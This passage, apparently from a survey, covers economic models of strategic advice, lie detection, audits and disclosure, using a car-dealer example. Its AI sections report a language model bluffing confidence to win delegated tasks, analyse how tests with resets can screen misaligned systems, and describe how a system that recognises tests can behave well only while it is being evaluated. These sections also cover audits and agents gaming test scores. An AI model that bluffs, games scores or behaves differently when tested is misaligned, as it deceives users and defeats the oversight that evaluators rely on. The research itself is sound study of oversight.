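At α = 0.5 this plan would fail, because α would stay at 0.5 after the first report, which is too low for her to listen to him on the order. In equilibrium, a hostile adviser lies about the first car with probability 4/7. Since more than half of hostile advisers expose themselves this way, an accurate first report raises α to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7) = 0.7, and she is then willing to follow him some of the time.

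A similar pattern appears in espionage. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study how actors manage and exploit a source of secret intelligence, and note that in equilibrium early trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

The buyer can use the 1.43 threshold to protect herself if she controls the size of her purchases. As long as each purchase is less than 43% larger than the last, a hostile adviser whose advice she follows gains nothing by waiting, so he lies at the first opportunity, when she has little to lose. Twenty increases of 41% take her from one car to about 1,000. The method fails if he expects a much larger decision later, or if she can't tell afterwards that he lied.

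Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, also find that stakes should start small, but for a different purpose. In their model the decision maker may have a hidden bias, and the informed party stops talking to her once she reveals it. Both want communication to last as long as possible. If the potential conflict is large, the stakes rise just fast enough to leave a biased decision maker indifferent between acting unbiased and acting on her bias. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Fast growth gives a biased party a reason to keep hiding its bias, whereas slow growth leads it to reveal the bias, so a buyer who fears a hostile adviser should prefer slow growth.

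### Honest advisers with a reputation to protect

Concern for reputation can also corrupt good advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies a decision maker who suspects her adviser of favouring one option, even though he wants exactly what she wants.

Suppose biased advisers recommend every car. If an adviser recommends a car that turns out to be good, the buyer learns nothing about him, because a biased adviser would have recommended it too. If he warns her against a car, she concludes that he isn't biased. An honest adviser who wants her to trust him on a much more important decision later may therefore warn her against a good car. Once honest advisers do this, their warnings tell her less about the cars. Morris shows that an adviser who cares enough about his reputation conveys no information in equilibrium. So a buyer who makes it too obvious which advice would make her suspicious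 may lose the honest advice too.

### A seller who may or may not mind lying

Buyers may believe a self-interested seller because they are unsure how much he dislikes lying, even if they don't think he is honest. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) gives buyers the same payoffs as in the car market. One seller meets a long line of buyers, each of whom sees his whole record of recommendations and outcomes. A sale is worth 1 to him, and each lie has a psychological cost *c* that only he knows. Since *c* is below 1, he is always tempted to lie to a buyer who would believe him.

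If buyers know *c*, he can earn no more than 0.3 per car in the 30% market, as much as an honest seller would. Now suppose they don't, and the highest cost they consider possible is *c*₁. Writing *g* for the share of good cars, Pei proves that the most a very patient seller can earn in equilibrium is

*g* × [1 + (*c*₁ − *c*) / (2*g* + *c*₁(1 − 2*g*))].

This comes to 0.49 per car for a seller who doesn't mind lying at all if buyers think his cost of lying could be as high as 0.5, and almost 0.6 if they think it could be almost 1. The dealer who could bind himself to a policy also earned 0.6. The formula contains no probabilities, so even a small chance that the seller has scruples is enough if he is patient.

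The seller achieves this payoff by lying, losing some trust, and rebuilding it with a run of true statements. Even the most scrupulous sellers in these equilibria lie occasionally, so buyers can't tell from one lie which kind of seller they face. A buyer should therefore expect this type of seller to have a mixed record, with trust lost and regained, whereas the hostile adviser's record is spotless until the end. Pei's figures are upper limits on the seller's payoff, which may be lower in other equilibria.

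The result changes if some sellers are ethical, meaning that they dislike lying more than they value a sale. An unscrupulous seller can then do worse when buyers also think he might be extremely ethical. Moderately ethical sellers could benefit from passing for extremely ethical ones, so they have to lie less often. A lie is then stronger evidence that a seller is unscrupulous.

### When the user sees only the results of what she delegates

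In these models, the decision maker learns the truth after every piece of advice. A record of messages alone doesn't reveal the sender's policy, as the example of the seller who swapped his labels showed and as *Marginal Reputation* (2024) points out. A buyer who learns the truth only about the cars she bought has more information than the messages alone, but less than these models assume.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) build this into a model of AI agents. A user has a series of tasks. She can do each task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent, which may fail. If success is worth *r*, her effort costs *e* and the fee is *c*, she should delegate when the agent's probability of success is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. With *r* = 10, *e* = 4 and *c* = 2, the threshold is 80%.

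The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees its results only on the tasks she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two tasks and prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either period. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would take a high report to mean that the task was easy and would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent would then claim high confidence in a hard task, since it could collect the fee and lose no trust by failing, and the user's belief would be false.

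How often the agent bluffs depends on how much of the user's trust it can lose and still be given tasks. Suppose the user delegates only after a high report. If she would still trust the agent enough to delegate after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose it the next fee, it still bluffs on every hard task when the current fee is large enough, relative to the next, to outweigh the risk of failing. Otherwise it bluffs on only some hard tasks, and does so more often the more she trusts it, because she is then readier to blame a failure on luck.

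An agent can also claim low confidence in an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user treats low reports at least as favourably as high ones. Honest agents report high confidence in easy tasks, which gives her a reason to favour high reports. An agent can therefore benefit from understating its confidence only when she thinks that fewer than half of all agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true probability of success on each task, which rules out honest error. They tested 100 combinations of the user's trust and the weight on the current fee. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail. As with the dealer's best policy, the user can rely on the warnings but not on the recommendations. If half of all tasks are easy, a high report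 raises the probability that a task is easy only from 50% to 64%, while a low report lowers it to about 4%.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. Its stated expectations account for the difference. It gave a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, although she was certain to, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately would presumably bluff more.

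In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice questions in mathematics and had to judge its own chances:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy when confidence is 0.90 or more | 87% | 74% |

The sender was already overconfident, and the incentive to win the task doubled its overconfidence. The incentive also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which a user can't restore by subtracting a fixed amount from every reported confidence.

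Arghal and colleagues used the reporting rates from the first experiment to calculate how much a user would lose over two tasks. They define the gains from delegation as her payoff with an honest agent minus her payoff from doing everything herself. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of these gains. If she knew the agent's reporting rates and responded as well as possible, she could recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71% of the loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so she would still lose almost half the gains.

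A more capable agent does less damage. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user benefits from using them only if at least 64% are able, and even when all of them are able she misses out on 36% of the gains. Too much suspicion also does harm. When more than 73% of the agents are able, the trusting user does better than a sophisticated user with wrong prior beliefs about them, because the sophisticated user turns down agents worth using.

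These losses are for an ideal Bayesian user and particular payoffs, so they are a poor forecast of what people lose in practice.

### Tests that look like real decisions

A user can get around both the missing outcomes and the well-timed lie by including cases whose answers she already knows. For example, a buyer can ask a dealer about cars that her mechanic has inspected. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out how much such tests can achieve with an AI system that may be misaligned. In their model, the user can only test the system and then decide whether to deploy it; she can't punish it or restrict what it does.

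Tests are worthless if the system can recognise them, because a misaligned system behaves well until deployment and then pursues its own goals. But the user can keep it from remembering earlier tests by running separate copies or resetting it after each test. If the real task also looks just like a test, the system has to behave the same way, on average, in both.

Suppose she runs *n* tests before one real decision, catches every misdeed in a test, and deploys the system only if it passes them all. If it misbehaves with probability *p* each time, it does undetected harm with probability

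*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The probability of harm is zero if a system never misbehaves, and also if it always does, because it then fails the first test. The probability is highest at *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), where it is 3.5% for 10 tests, 0.37% for 100, and roughly 0.37/(*n* + 1) in general. This limit applies to any system, whatever its goals.

The limit on expected loss falls slowly as she runs more tests, so keeping it at the same level requires the number of tests to grow in proportion to the possible loss. If a single misdeed would cause a loss of 10,000, as with the failing brakes, the expected loss from a misaligned system could still be as high as 37 after 100 tests. She would need about 3,700 tests to bring the limit down to 1.

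The number of real decisions matters just as much. If the system will make *m* of them, the probability that it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once is at most

[*n*/(*n* + *m*)]^(*n*/*m*) × *m*/(*n* + *m*).

The limit depends only on the ratio of *n* to *m*. It is again 3.5% with ten tests for every real decision, but 25% with equal numbers of each. A user who wants to rely on a system for years therefore has to keep testing it.

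Most misaligned systems would do less harm than these limits allow. In the main case that Chen and colleagues study, the system gains *R* if it misbehaves after deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well after deployment, and gets 0 if the user doesn't deploy it. It then does best to behave well with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1), where *n* is the number of tests. With *R* = 10 and 10 tests, this is 83%. The system passes all ten tests 15% of the time and does undetected harm 2.6% of the time. With 100 tests, it behaves well 90% of the time but passes them all only about once in 37,000 attempts. Behaving well more often would improve its chances of passing, but deployment would soon no longer be worth having.

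Other misaligned systems would rather behave well in use than not be used at all. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability *q* each time and has to pass nine tests before use, its expected payoff is *q*⁹ × [*q* + 10(1 − *q*)]. This rises with *q* up to *q* = 1, so nine tests are enough to make the system behave well every time. Chen and colleagues call this the disciplining effect of tests, as opposed to the screening effect of catching systems that misbehave.

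A human dealer can't be reset, but the buyer can keep him from knowing which decision is real by drawing the number of tests at random. If she is equally likely to run any number from 0 to 10, the first lie he tells affects the real decision with probability at most 1/11, or about 9%. But whenever she draws 0, she has to follow the advice of a dealer she hasn't tested, even though a hostile one would lie immediately. If α is too low for her to trust an untested dealer, she will want to go back on the plan.

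Chen and colleagues prove that if she can't commit to such a plan, testing an agent that remembers earlier tests is useless to her. A misaligned agent knows that the last case she could give it must be real, so it misbehaves then if it hasn't already. She foresees this, so good behavior up to that point leaves α unchanged. If the agent doesn't remember earlier tests, she can screen out nearly all misaligned agents without any commitment.

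### When the sender can recognise a test

Tewolde and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests.

Partial recognition weakens tests gradually. Suppose real decisions always look real to the sender, and so does a fraction *f* of the tests. It can behave perfectly whenever it spots a test and misbehave with probability *p* the rest of the time. It then does undetected harm with probability *p*(1 − *fp*)ⁿ, which can be up to 1/*f* times the earlier limit:

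| Tests that look real | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Half | 7% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| One in ten | 35% | 3.7% | 0.37% |
| One in 100 | 90% | 37% | 3.7% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So if only ten of a hundred tests are convincing, the hundred protect the user about as well as ten convincing tests would. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned system if everything it might notice in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This holds however the clues the system sees are related from one test to the next.

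The size of a decision is an obvious clue to whether the sender is being tested. A hostile adviser who tells the truth about single cars but lies about an order for 1,000 has in effect recognised the single cars as tests. To learn how he would treat the large order, the buyer has to show him large orders that he believes she might place. Subject matter can be another clue. Tewolde and colleagues model a system that faces several scenarios, such as a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. The system may behave well in one scenario to get the chance to misbehave in another, so good results in the first are weak evidence about the second.

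A tester has to measure how well a particular AI system recognises tests. She could give it a mixture of tests and past real cases and ask it to sort them. If it sorts them well, the tests are weak, but she learns less if it sorts them badly, because a misaligned system would have reason to pretend it can't tell them apart. She could also ask a different system to sort them, to find out at least whether the tests contain clues.

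Disguised tests don't work for some tasks. Chen and colleagues require that the user can simulate the task convincingly, that the system's actions have real consequences only in deployment, and that she can judge the result. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but if the task is to plan something that unfolds over years, she may be unable to simulate it or to recognise a bad answer. The model also leaves out what happens after a failed test. If the user would replace a rejected system with another that has similar aims, the first has less reason to behave well.

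### Choosing when bad news comes out

A source can also report accurately until it has something to hide. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, study a sender that knows when a hidden change has happened and a receiver that must decide when to act on it. In their motivating example, a hedge fund holds an asset that will fail at some unknown date. The fund wants to delay the downgrade so that it has time to sell. A rating agency incurs one penalty for downgrading a sound asset and another for each period it is late in downgrading a failed one, and it can buy audits. The fund commits in advance to how its reports will look before and after the failure.

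The agency's best rule is to act once the probability that the asset has failed crosses a threshold, which depends on what it believes about the timing. Suppose the asset fails with probability 5% each month, a false alarm costs 20 and each month's delay costs 1. If the agency receives no information at all, it should wait as long as the expected cost of another month's delay is below the expected saving on false alarms. With ρ for the probability that the asset has already failed, this means

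1 × ρ < 20 × 0.05 × (1 − ρ),

or ρ below one half. Without any news, ρ passes one half in month 14, and the agency downgrades. Silence therefore doesn't protect the fund for long.

An honest fund does better, because the asset lasts 20 months on average and the agency can wait for the announcement. But the fund does best of the three if it delays the announcement by a random time. Suppose it always reports "sound" before the failure, and after the failure it admits the truth with probability 10% each month and otherwise reports "sound". As long as the agency hears "sound", ρ never rises above 0.47, so the agency keeps waiting for an admission. On average, the admission comes in month 29, nine months after the failure.

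| The fund's policy | Average month of the downgrade |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 14 |
| Announces the failure at once | 20 |
| Admits the failure with probability 10% each month | 29 |

The agency knows the policy and still waits, because every month of "sound" is some evidence that the asset hasn't failed. This is the dealer's 3/7 policy spread out over time. Budkuley and Choudhari prove that the concave envelope again gives the sender's best payoff, now calculated from the receiver's belief when she acts. Their numerical example is less telling, because the sender's payoff rises from 0 under silence to 0.2, which full disclosure would also have earned.

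They argue that a receiver who can choose her own probes as she goes along limits what the sender can gain. In the example, when ρ is close to 0.47, an audit that reliably detects a failure saves the agency 0.47 × 10 months of delay on average, or nearly five months. An audit that costs less than that delay is worth buying, even though the sender has so far always reported that the asset is sound.

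## Verifying individual claims

A buyer making one large purchase can't build up a record of the dealer's advice, so she has to check what he says about this car. A lie detector or an audit of his statements catches only false claims, so he can still truthfully say that the car has never been in a crash and leave out its worn gearbox. To protect herself against omissions, she has to ask for documents and treat a missing one as bad news.

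### Detectors that miss some lies

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a committed sender who makes a statement about which state is true. A detector flags each false statement with probability *q* and never flags a true one. The decision maker sees both the statement and any flag.

Suppose the detector catches half of all lies. If the car dealer kept to his old policy of calling 300 good cars and 300 bad ones "good", the detector would expose 150 of the bad ones, and the buyer would earn 0.15 per car. But the dealer does better by calling 600 bad cars "good". The detector exposes 300 of them, and the other 300 get through as before. In general, if the detector catches a share *q* of lies, he lies about a share (3/7)/(1 − *q*) of the bad cars, so that 3/7 of them get through. At *q* = 4/7, or 57%, he is lying about every bad car and can't compensate for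 a better detector.

| Lies flagged | Bad cars he calls "good", out of 700 | Cars sold per 1,000 | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| 25% | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 50% | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 57% | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| 80% | 667 | 467 | 0.13 |

At 80%, if he calls every car "good", he sells the 300 good cars and the 140 bad ones that escape detection, and the buyer earns 0.16. He can sell slightly more by calling 167 good cars and 33 bad ones "bad" and the rest "good". The detector flags 133 of the 167 false "bad" labels, so the buyer knows those cars are good. She can't tell the other 33 good cars from the 33 bad ones he truthfully calls "bad". A car he calls "bad" without being flagged is therefore as likely to be good as not, and she buys it. He sells 467 cars and she earns 0.13.

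This scheme needs almost perfect commitment. The dealer can now sell a bad car by calling it "bad", with no risk of a flag, so if he were free to choose, he would call every bad car "bad". By Min and Ederer's formula, the scheme works at *q* = 80% only if the dealer's commitment binds him at least 20 times in 21. Otherwise he calls every car "good", and the buyer gets the 0.16.

With weak commitment, a better detector can hurt the buyer. If the dealer's commitment binds him a third of the time, his praise doesn't persuade her until the detector catches 36% of lies. Until then, his best strategy is to call good cars "bad" and hope that the detector exposes him. Each time it does, she buys a good car, so her payoff rises to 0.11. Beyond 36%, his praise becomes persuasive again, and her payoff drops to 0 and stays there until the detector catches 57% of lies.

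Min and Ederer also prove that a committed sender who is allowed to make vague statements can make a lie detector of any accuracy useless. The dealer says "this car is either good or bad" about the 600 cars he wants to sell, and "bad" about the rest. All of these statements are true, so the detector has no lies to find.

Precise language doesn't help if there are more than two states. Suppose half of the 700 bad cars have fault A and half have fault B. The dealer reports fault A for 150 good cars and 150 cars with fault B, reports fault B for 150 good cars and 150 cars with fault A, and calls the other 400 good. Since every statement is false, the buyer learns nothing new from a flag. She again buys 600 cars, half of them bad.

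An inspection of the car itself is harder for the dealer to offset. If it reveals the car's quality with probability *q* whatever he says, he can influence the buyer only when it fails, and she earns 0.3*q*. She therefore gains 0.15 from an inspection that works half the time, but nothing from a lie detector that works as often.

### Detection when the sender has promised nothing

Lie detectors can help much more against cheap talk when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) adds a lie detector to Crawford and Sobel's model and shows that it can make complete honesty possible even if it misses most lies.

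Suppose a detector catches half the lies told by the garage that wants its customer to spend £50 too much. When a figure is flagged, the customer spends £110 less than that figure, or £110 more if the figure is below £110. If the garage tells the truth, she spends £50 less than it would like, which gives it a squared loss of 2,500. If it lies, her spending may be closer to what it wants when the lie goes undetected, but will be much further away when the lie is caught. The garage's average squared loss from lying is at least 3,025, so it tells the truth.

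With harsher responses, the customer could rely on a detector that catches little more than 1% of lies. But the garage never lies in this equilibrium, so she never carries out these responses. The equilibrium depends on what she would believe if the garage did lie, and less honest equilibria also exist. No imperfect detector can make the garage fully honest if its bias is more than a quarter of the range, here £250.

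Honesty can break down when the detector is nearly perfect, because the garage can then get caught on purpose. If the customer responded to an exposed claim of "£80" by spending £1,000, a garage with a £950 job would say "£80" in order to be caught. Balbuzanov shows that if vague claims are allowed, honesty is possible with any sufficiently accurate detector. Vague claims therefore help the customer here, although they made detection useless against the committed dealer.

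A dealer who always wants the highest price shares fewer interests with the buyer, but lie detection can still make him partly honest. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes a model by Dziuda and Salas (2018) in which the lowest types imitate the highest and the moderate types tell the truth. For example, suppose cars are worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the buyer offers what she thinks a car is worth on average, and the detector catches half of all lies.

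| True value | What the dealer claims | What the buyer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | A value between 60 and 100 | 60, or 20 if the detector flags the claim |
| 40 to 60 | The true value | The true value |
| 60 to 100 | The true value | 60 |

A dealer who lies gets 40 on average, so a dealer whose car is worth 50 prefers to tell the truth. Dealers with the best cars lose the most, because the buyer can't distinguish them from liars who weren't caught.

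Sadakane and Tam's model lets the receiver decide, after hearing a claim, whether to pay to inspect it. In the receiver's best equilibrium when all states are equally likely, senders who observe the highest and lowest states make precise claims, which she inspects at random. Senders who observe the middle states make a vague but true claim, which she does not inspect. The information she gets from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so her whole gain comes from the risk of inspection deterring senders in the middle states from lying.

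They also find that a check that only exposes lies is worth more to her than an equally priced one that reveals the true state. In the example above, a dealer who overstates a car worth 50 and gets caught receives an offer of 20. If the check revealed the true value, he would get 50, the same as if he had been honest, so he would risk nothing by overstating. A buyer who negotiates prices with uncommitted dealers may therefore do better to check their claims than to check the car, but she should check the car when she faces a yes-or-no purchase from a dealer who can compensate for a detector.

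### Audits with penalties

If the buyer can punish lies, she doesn't have to catch many of them. Suppose a lie brings the dealer *g* if she doesn't audit it. If she does, he forfeits *g* and loses a further *F*. When she audits a share *a* of his claims, lying brings him

(1 − *a*)*g* − *aF* on average,

which is negative when *a* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *F*). If a sale is worth 1 to him and the fine is 4, an audit rate just above 20% deters him. With a fine of 99, just above 1% is enough.

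The audit rate needed to deter a lie depends on what the dealer gains from it, not on what the buyer loses. He earns the same commission on a car with failing brakes as on any other bad car, so the same rate deters him. But he will look for the lie that pays best. If he earns 3 on a luxury car and the fine is still 4, she needs to audit 3/7 of his claims about luxury cars.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for benefit offices, lenders and tax authorities. They cite two real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so the formula gives audit rates of 10% to 20%. Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus up to $100, so an audit rate of about 5% would be enough for a $5 toll.

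An honest dealer recommends 300 cars in 1,000, so if the buyer inspects 20% of the recommended cars, she makes 60 inspections. If each inspection costs her 0.1, she earns 0.294 per car offered, compared with 0.2 if she had to inspect all 1,000 cars herself.

However, once the dealer is honest, she has no reason to pay for inspections, and if she stops, he will start lying again. Unless she can commit to an inspection rate, they settle at a point where he still lies sometimes. An inspection costs 0.1 and saves her 1 if the car is bad, so it is worthwhile only if at least 10% of recommended cars are bad. The dealer therefore recommends about 33 bad cars along with the 300 good ones, she inspects 20% of the cars he recommends, and she earns 0.267.

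In this equilibrium, raising the fine lets the buyer audit less often but doesn't reduce the number of lies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model where one AI system answers questions and another audits the answers. Making audits cheaper or rewarding the auditor for catching lies does reduce their number. If the buyer could keep the fine of 4, each bad car she caught would be worth 5 to her, and the dealer could slip in only about six bad cars. By contrast, Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties can only help an auditor that can commit to its audit rates.

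Agarwal and colleagues also trained a pair of language models in these roles on programming problems. A third program kept adjusting the rewards, because two systems that learn gradually don't generally settle at the equilibrium. This method reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative training methods. Training the answering model without an auditor mostly taught it not to answer.

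### Senders that penalties do not deter

A hostile sender may value the harm it does far more than any fine. If it doesn't care about penalties at all, *F* is 0 and the formula gives an audit rate of 100%. Audits then stop only the lies they catch and don't deter others. If an adviser inverts every report, and the buyer audits a fifth of his recommendations and follows the rest, she avoids 140 of the 700 bad cars but still loses 0.56 per car offered. To buy any of the 300 good cars, which he warns her against, she would have to audit his warnings too.

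Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more or less likely, so their penalties can work on an AI system that doesn't care about being punished. But training can penalise only the lies that the auditor catches.

Often the worst available penalty is to stop dealing with the sender. If the dealer keeps the profit *g* from a lie even when the buyer finds out, she has to audit a share *g*/*F* of his claims to deter him, where *F* is the value he puts on her future business. With 20 future sales worth 0.3 each, she has to audit 17%. With three sales left, *F* is 0.9 and the required share is above 100%, so even auditing every claim wouldn't deter him. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a planner whose only threat is exclusion, when an agent has too little future benefit to lose.

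Penalties also change who lies. In *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, Konrad, Lohse and Qari filmed people in a tax experiment with random audits and fines, and asked students to judge who was cheating. Across 9,240 judgements, the students detected deception significantly less than half the time, and did worse when audit pressure was stronger. The fines had deterred the poor liars, so the people who still lied were the skilled ones. A buyer who fines her dealers should therefore put less trust in her impression of those who still make bold claims.

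### Documents, and how to read silence

Now suppose the dealer can show or hide a certificate that he can't forge. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed why hiding it may be pointless. Take cars worth anything from 0 to 100 again. If buyers paid the average of 50 for a car sold without showing a certificate, every dealer with a better car would show his certificate. The remaining cars would then be worth 25 on average, so dealers with cars worth more than 25 would show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the dealer with the worst car has nothing to gain by showing his certificate.

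The buyer gets full information without a detector or a fine if she treats the dealer's silence as the worst news consistent with it. To do this, she has to know that he has a certificate, that showing it costs him nothing, and what he wants her to believe.

Doubt about whether he has one weakens the argument quickly. Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this case for company managers. A dealer with a bad car can pass for one who never had it tested, so buyers pay more for silence and more dealers choose it:

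| Dealers who have a certificate | Those who hide it |
|---|---|
| 50% | All whose cars are worth less than 41 |
| 90% | All whose cars are worth less than 24 |
| 99% | All whose cars are worth less than 9 |
| 100% | None |

When a buyer can only accept or reject each car, a dealer can sell every bad car by hiding the bad reports. Suppose 90% of cars are good and the dealer has reports on 80% of them, equally for good and bad cars. Out of 1,000 cars, he shows 720 good reports. The other 280 are 180 good cars and 20 bad ones that nobody tested, plus 80 bad ones whose reports he has hidden. Since most of the 280 are good, the buyer takes them all and earns 0.8 per car, as much as she would without any reports. If she could make him show every report, she would earn 0.88. Hiding bad reports stops working only when he has reports on more than 8/9 of the cars. The buyer therefore benefits from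 finding out which tests a dealer has run, even if she can't see the results.

If showing a certificate costs a dealer 10, dealers whose cars are worth less than 20 stay silent, because buyers pay 10 for an uncertified car and these dealers would net less than 10 by certifying. The argument also fails if the buyer treats silence as uninformative, like the buyer who assumed that nobody had tested the parts missing from the inspection report.

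A hostile dealer would rather hide good news. If the buyer assumes every undocumented car is bad, the dealer stays silent about the good ones and she buys nothing. Compared with having no advice, she loses nothing in the 30% market but 0.8 per car in the 90% market. Treating silence as bad news is safe only if she knows which way the dealer wants to push her, or if she wouldn't have bought anyway.

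The type of decision matters too. Balbuzanov notes that in a wide class of games with verifiable messages, including those with preferences like the garage's, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. A garage that could document the right amount would therefore have to reveal it. The buyer who can only buy or walk away is less safe, because a dealer with several kinds of fault to mention can use vague true statements to sell 600 cars. She can block this by asking a specific question, such as whether the car has any fault, and treating any answer other than "no" as a yes.

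Requiring statements to be true can also help the sender, as it helped the dealer with only one kind of bad car. Titova and Zhang point out that a sender can be better or worse off under this requirement than under cheap talk.

### When checking costs money

A buyer can gain from the option to inspect without ever using it. Suppose an inspection costs *c* and reveals a car's quality, and she can order one after hearing the committed dealer's advice. If her posterior that the car is good is *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 from buying at once and *p* − *c* from inspecting first, because she then buys only good cars. She skips the inspection if *p* is at least 1 − *c*. The dealer does best to raise her posterior to exactly that level, since he would lose the sale of every bad car if she inspected.

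| Cost of an inspection | Her payoff without the dealer | Her payoff with his advice | Cars sold per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 316 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 333 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 500 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 0 | 600 |

An inspection that costs 0.40 is too expensive to use on every car, but the threat of it still gains her 0.10. Matysková and Montes (2023) proved more generally that a sender whose evidence costs it nothing has an optimal policy that leaves the receiver no reason to investigate further.

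Cheaper inspections can leave receivers worse off if the sender has to pay for its evidence. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models receivers with different inspection costs and a sender who pays more for more informative evidence. By its formulas, the following results hold in the car market for a range of evidence costs. When buyers' inspection costs run from 0 to 0.67, the dealer pays for evidence that clears 600 cars and condemns 400, and buyers inspect 45% of all cars and earn 0.11 on average. When the highest inspection cost falls to 0.50, the dealer stops providing evidence. Buyers then inspect 60% of the cars but earn only 0.09, and the dealer is worse off too. So more frequent inspections don't prove that buyers are better informed, and anyone who subsidises inspections should find out whether sellers have cut back on their own testing.

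Even honest advice can lead people to check less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who receive AI advice and then decide what further information to buy. It measures the quality of their decisions without subtracting the cost of the information. For example, a buyer who would otherwise inspect every car, at a cost of 0.25 each, might consult the honest adviser who recommends 90% of good cars and 20% of bad ones. She then inspects only the cars he recommends and misses the 30 good ones he doesn't. The value of her decisions falls from 0.30 to 0.27 per car, but her average spending on inspections falls from 0.25 to 0.10 per car, so she is better off overall. When a doctor saves time in this way, however, the patient gets worse decisions and may not benefit from the time saved.

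Tools can often check only some of a sender's claims. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a game between two language models in which the receiver can pay to check certain claims, though the results may be wrong. A sender that knows which claims the tools can't check can put its falsehoods in those, so finding no errors in the checked claims is only weak evidence that the others are true.

A company that runs many AI agents has to weigh verification against other spending. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose agents partly pursue a score, such as passing software tests, instead of doing what the firm needs. Verification, such as hidden tests, makes pursuing the score less rewarding, and each further unit of it reduces the weight an agent puts on its score by the same proportion. In this model, society as a whole would gain if all firms moved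 a little money from additional AI capacity to verification, because useful output would stay about the same and the agents would waste less effort on their scores. This is true even though firms that choose for themselves don't necessarily buy too little verification.

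## Consulting several senders with different aims

A second opinion is often cheaper than an inspection, but whether it protects the buyer depends on what the second sender would gain by exposing the first sender.

### A rival who can add evidence

Suppose the dealer follows his best policy from the original market and recommends 300 good cars and 300 bad ones in every 1,000. A rival, who hopes to sell the buyer something else, wants her to turn down all of them. He proves to her that ten of the 300 good cars are good. This hurts the dealer, even though it confirms some of his recommendations, because only 290 of the other 590 recommended cars are good. Her posterior that any one of those is good drops from 50% to 49%, so she buys none of them.

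The dealer can bring the buyer's posterior back to one half by proving that ten of the 590 cars are bad. The rival then proves that a few more cars are good. As long as any group mixes good and bad cars, one of the two men gains by splitting it, so in equilibrium they reveal everything. The buyer earns 0.3 per car, although neither man cares about her.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) gives a general test for which posteriors can arise when several senders choose their evidence simultaneously. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so a posterior can arise only if no sender would gain by splitting it further. This means that every sender's payoff graph must touch its concave envelope at that posterior. The dealer's graph touches its envelope at 0 and from one half up, and the rival's does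 so below one half and at 1, so only the posteriors 0 and 1 can arise.

They also prove that competition never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative, whether it increases because senders stop colluding, more senders join, or their aims diverge. This result requires that each sender can produce any evidence it likes, including evidence tied to what the others have shown. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition is ambiguous when senders have a narrower choice of tests.

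Laboratory results show a similar but weaker effect. Wu and Ye (2021), in an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two who revealed information in turn. The pair revealed more in total and receivers earned more, but the pair did not reveal everything, although the theory predicts that they would.

### Two senders with the same aim

If a second dealer who earns a commission on the same cars replaces the rival, neither dealer has a reason to break up the group of 600, so the outcome with one dealer is still an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither dealer could hide what the other reveals, but both would rather avoid it.

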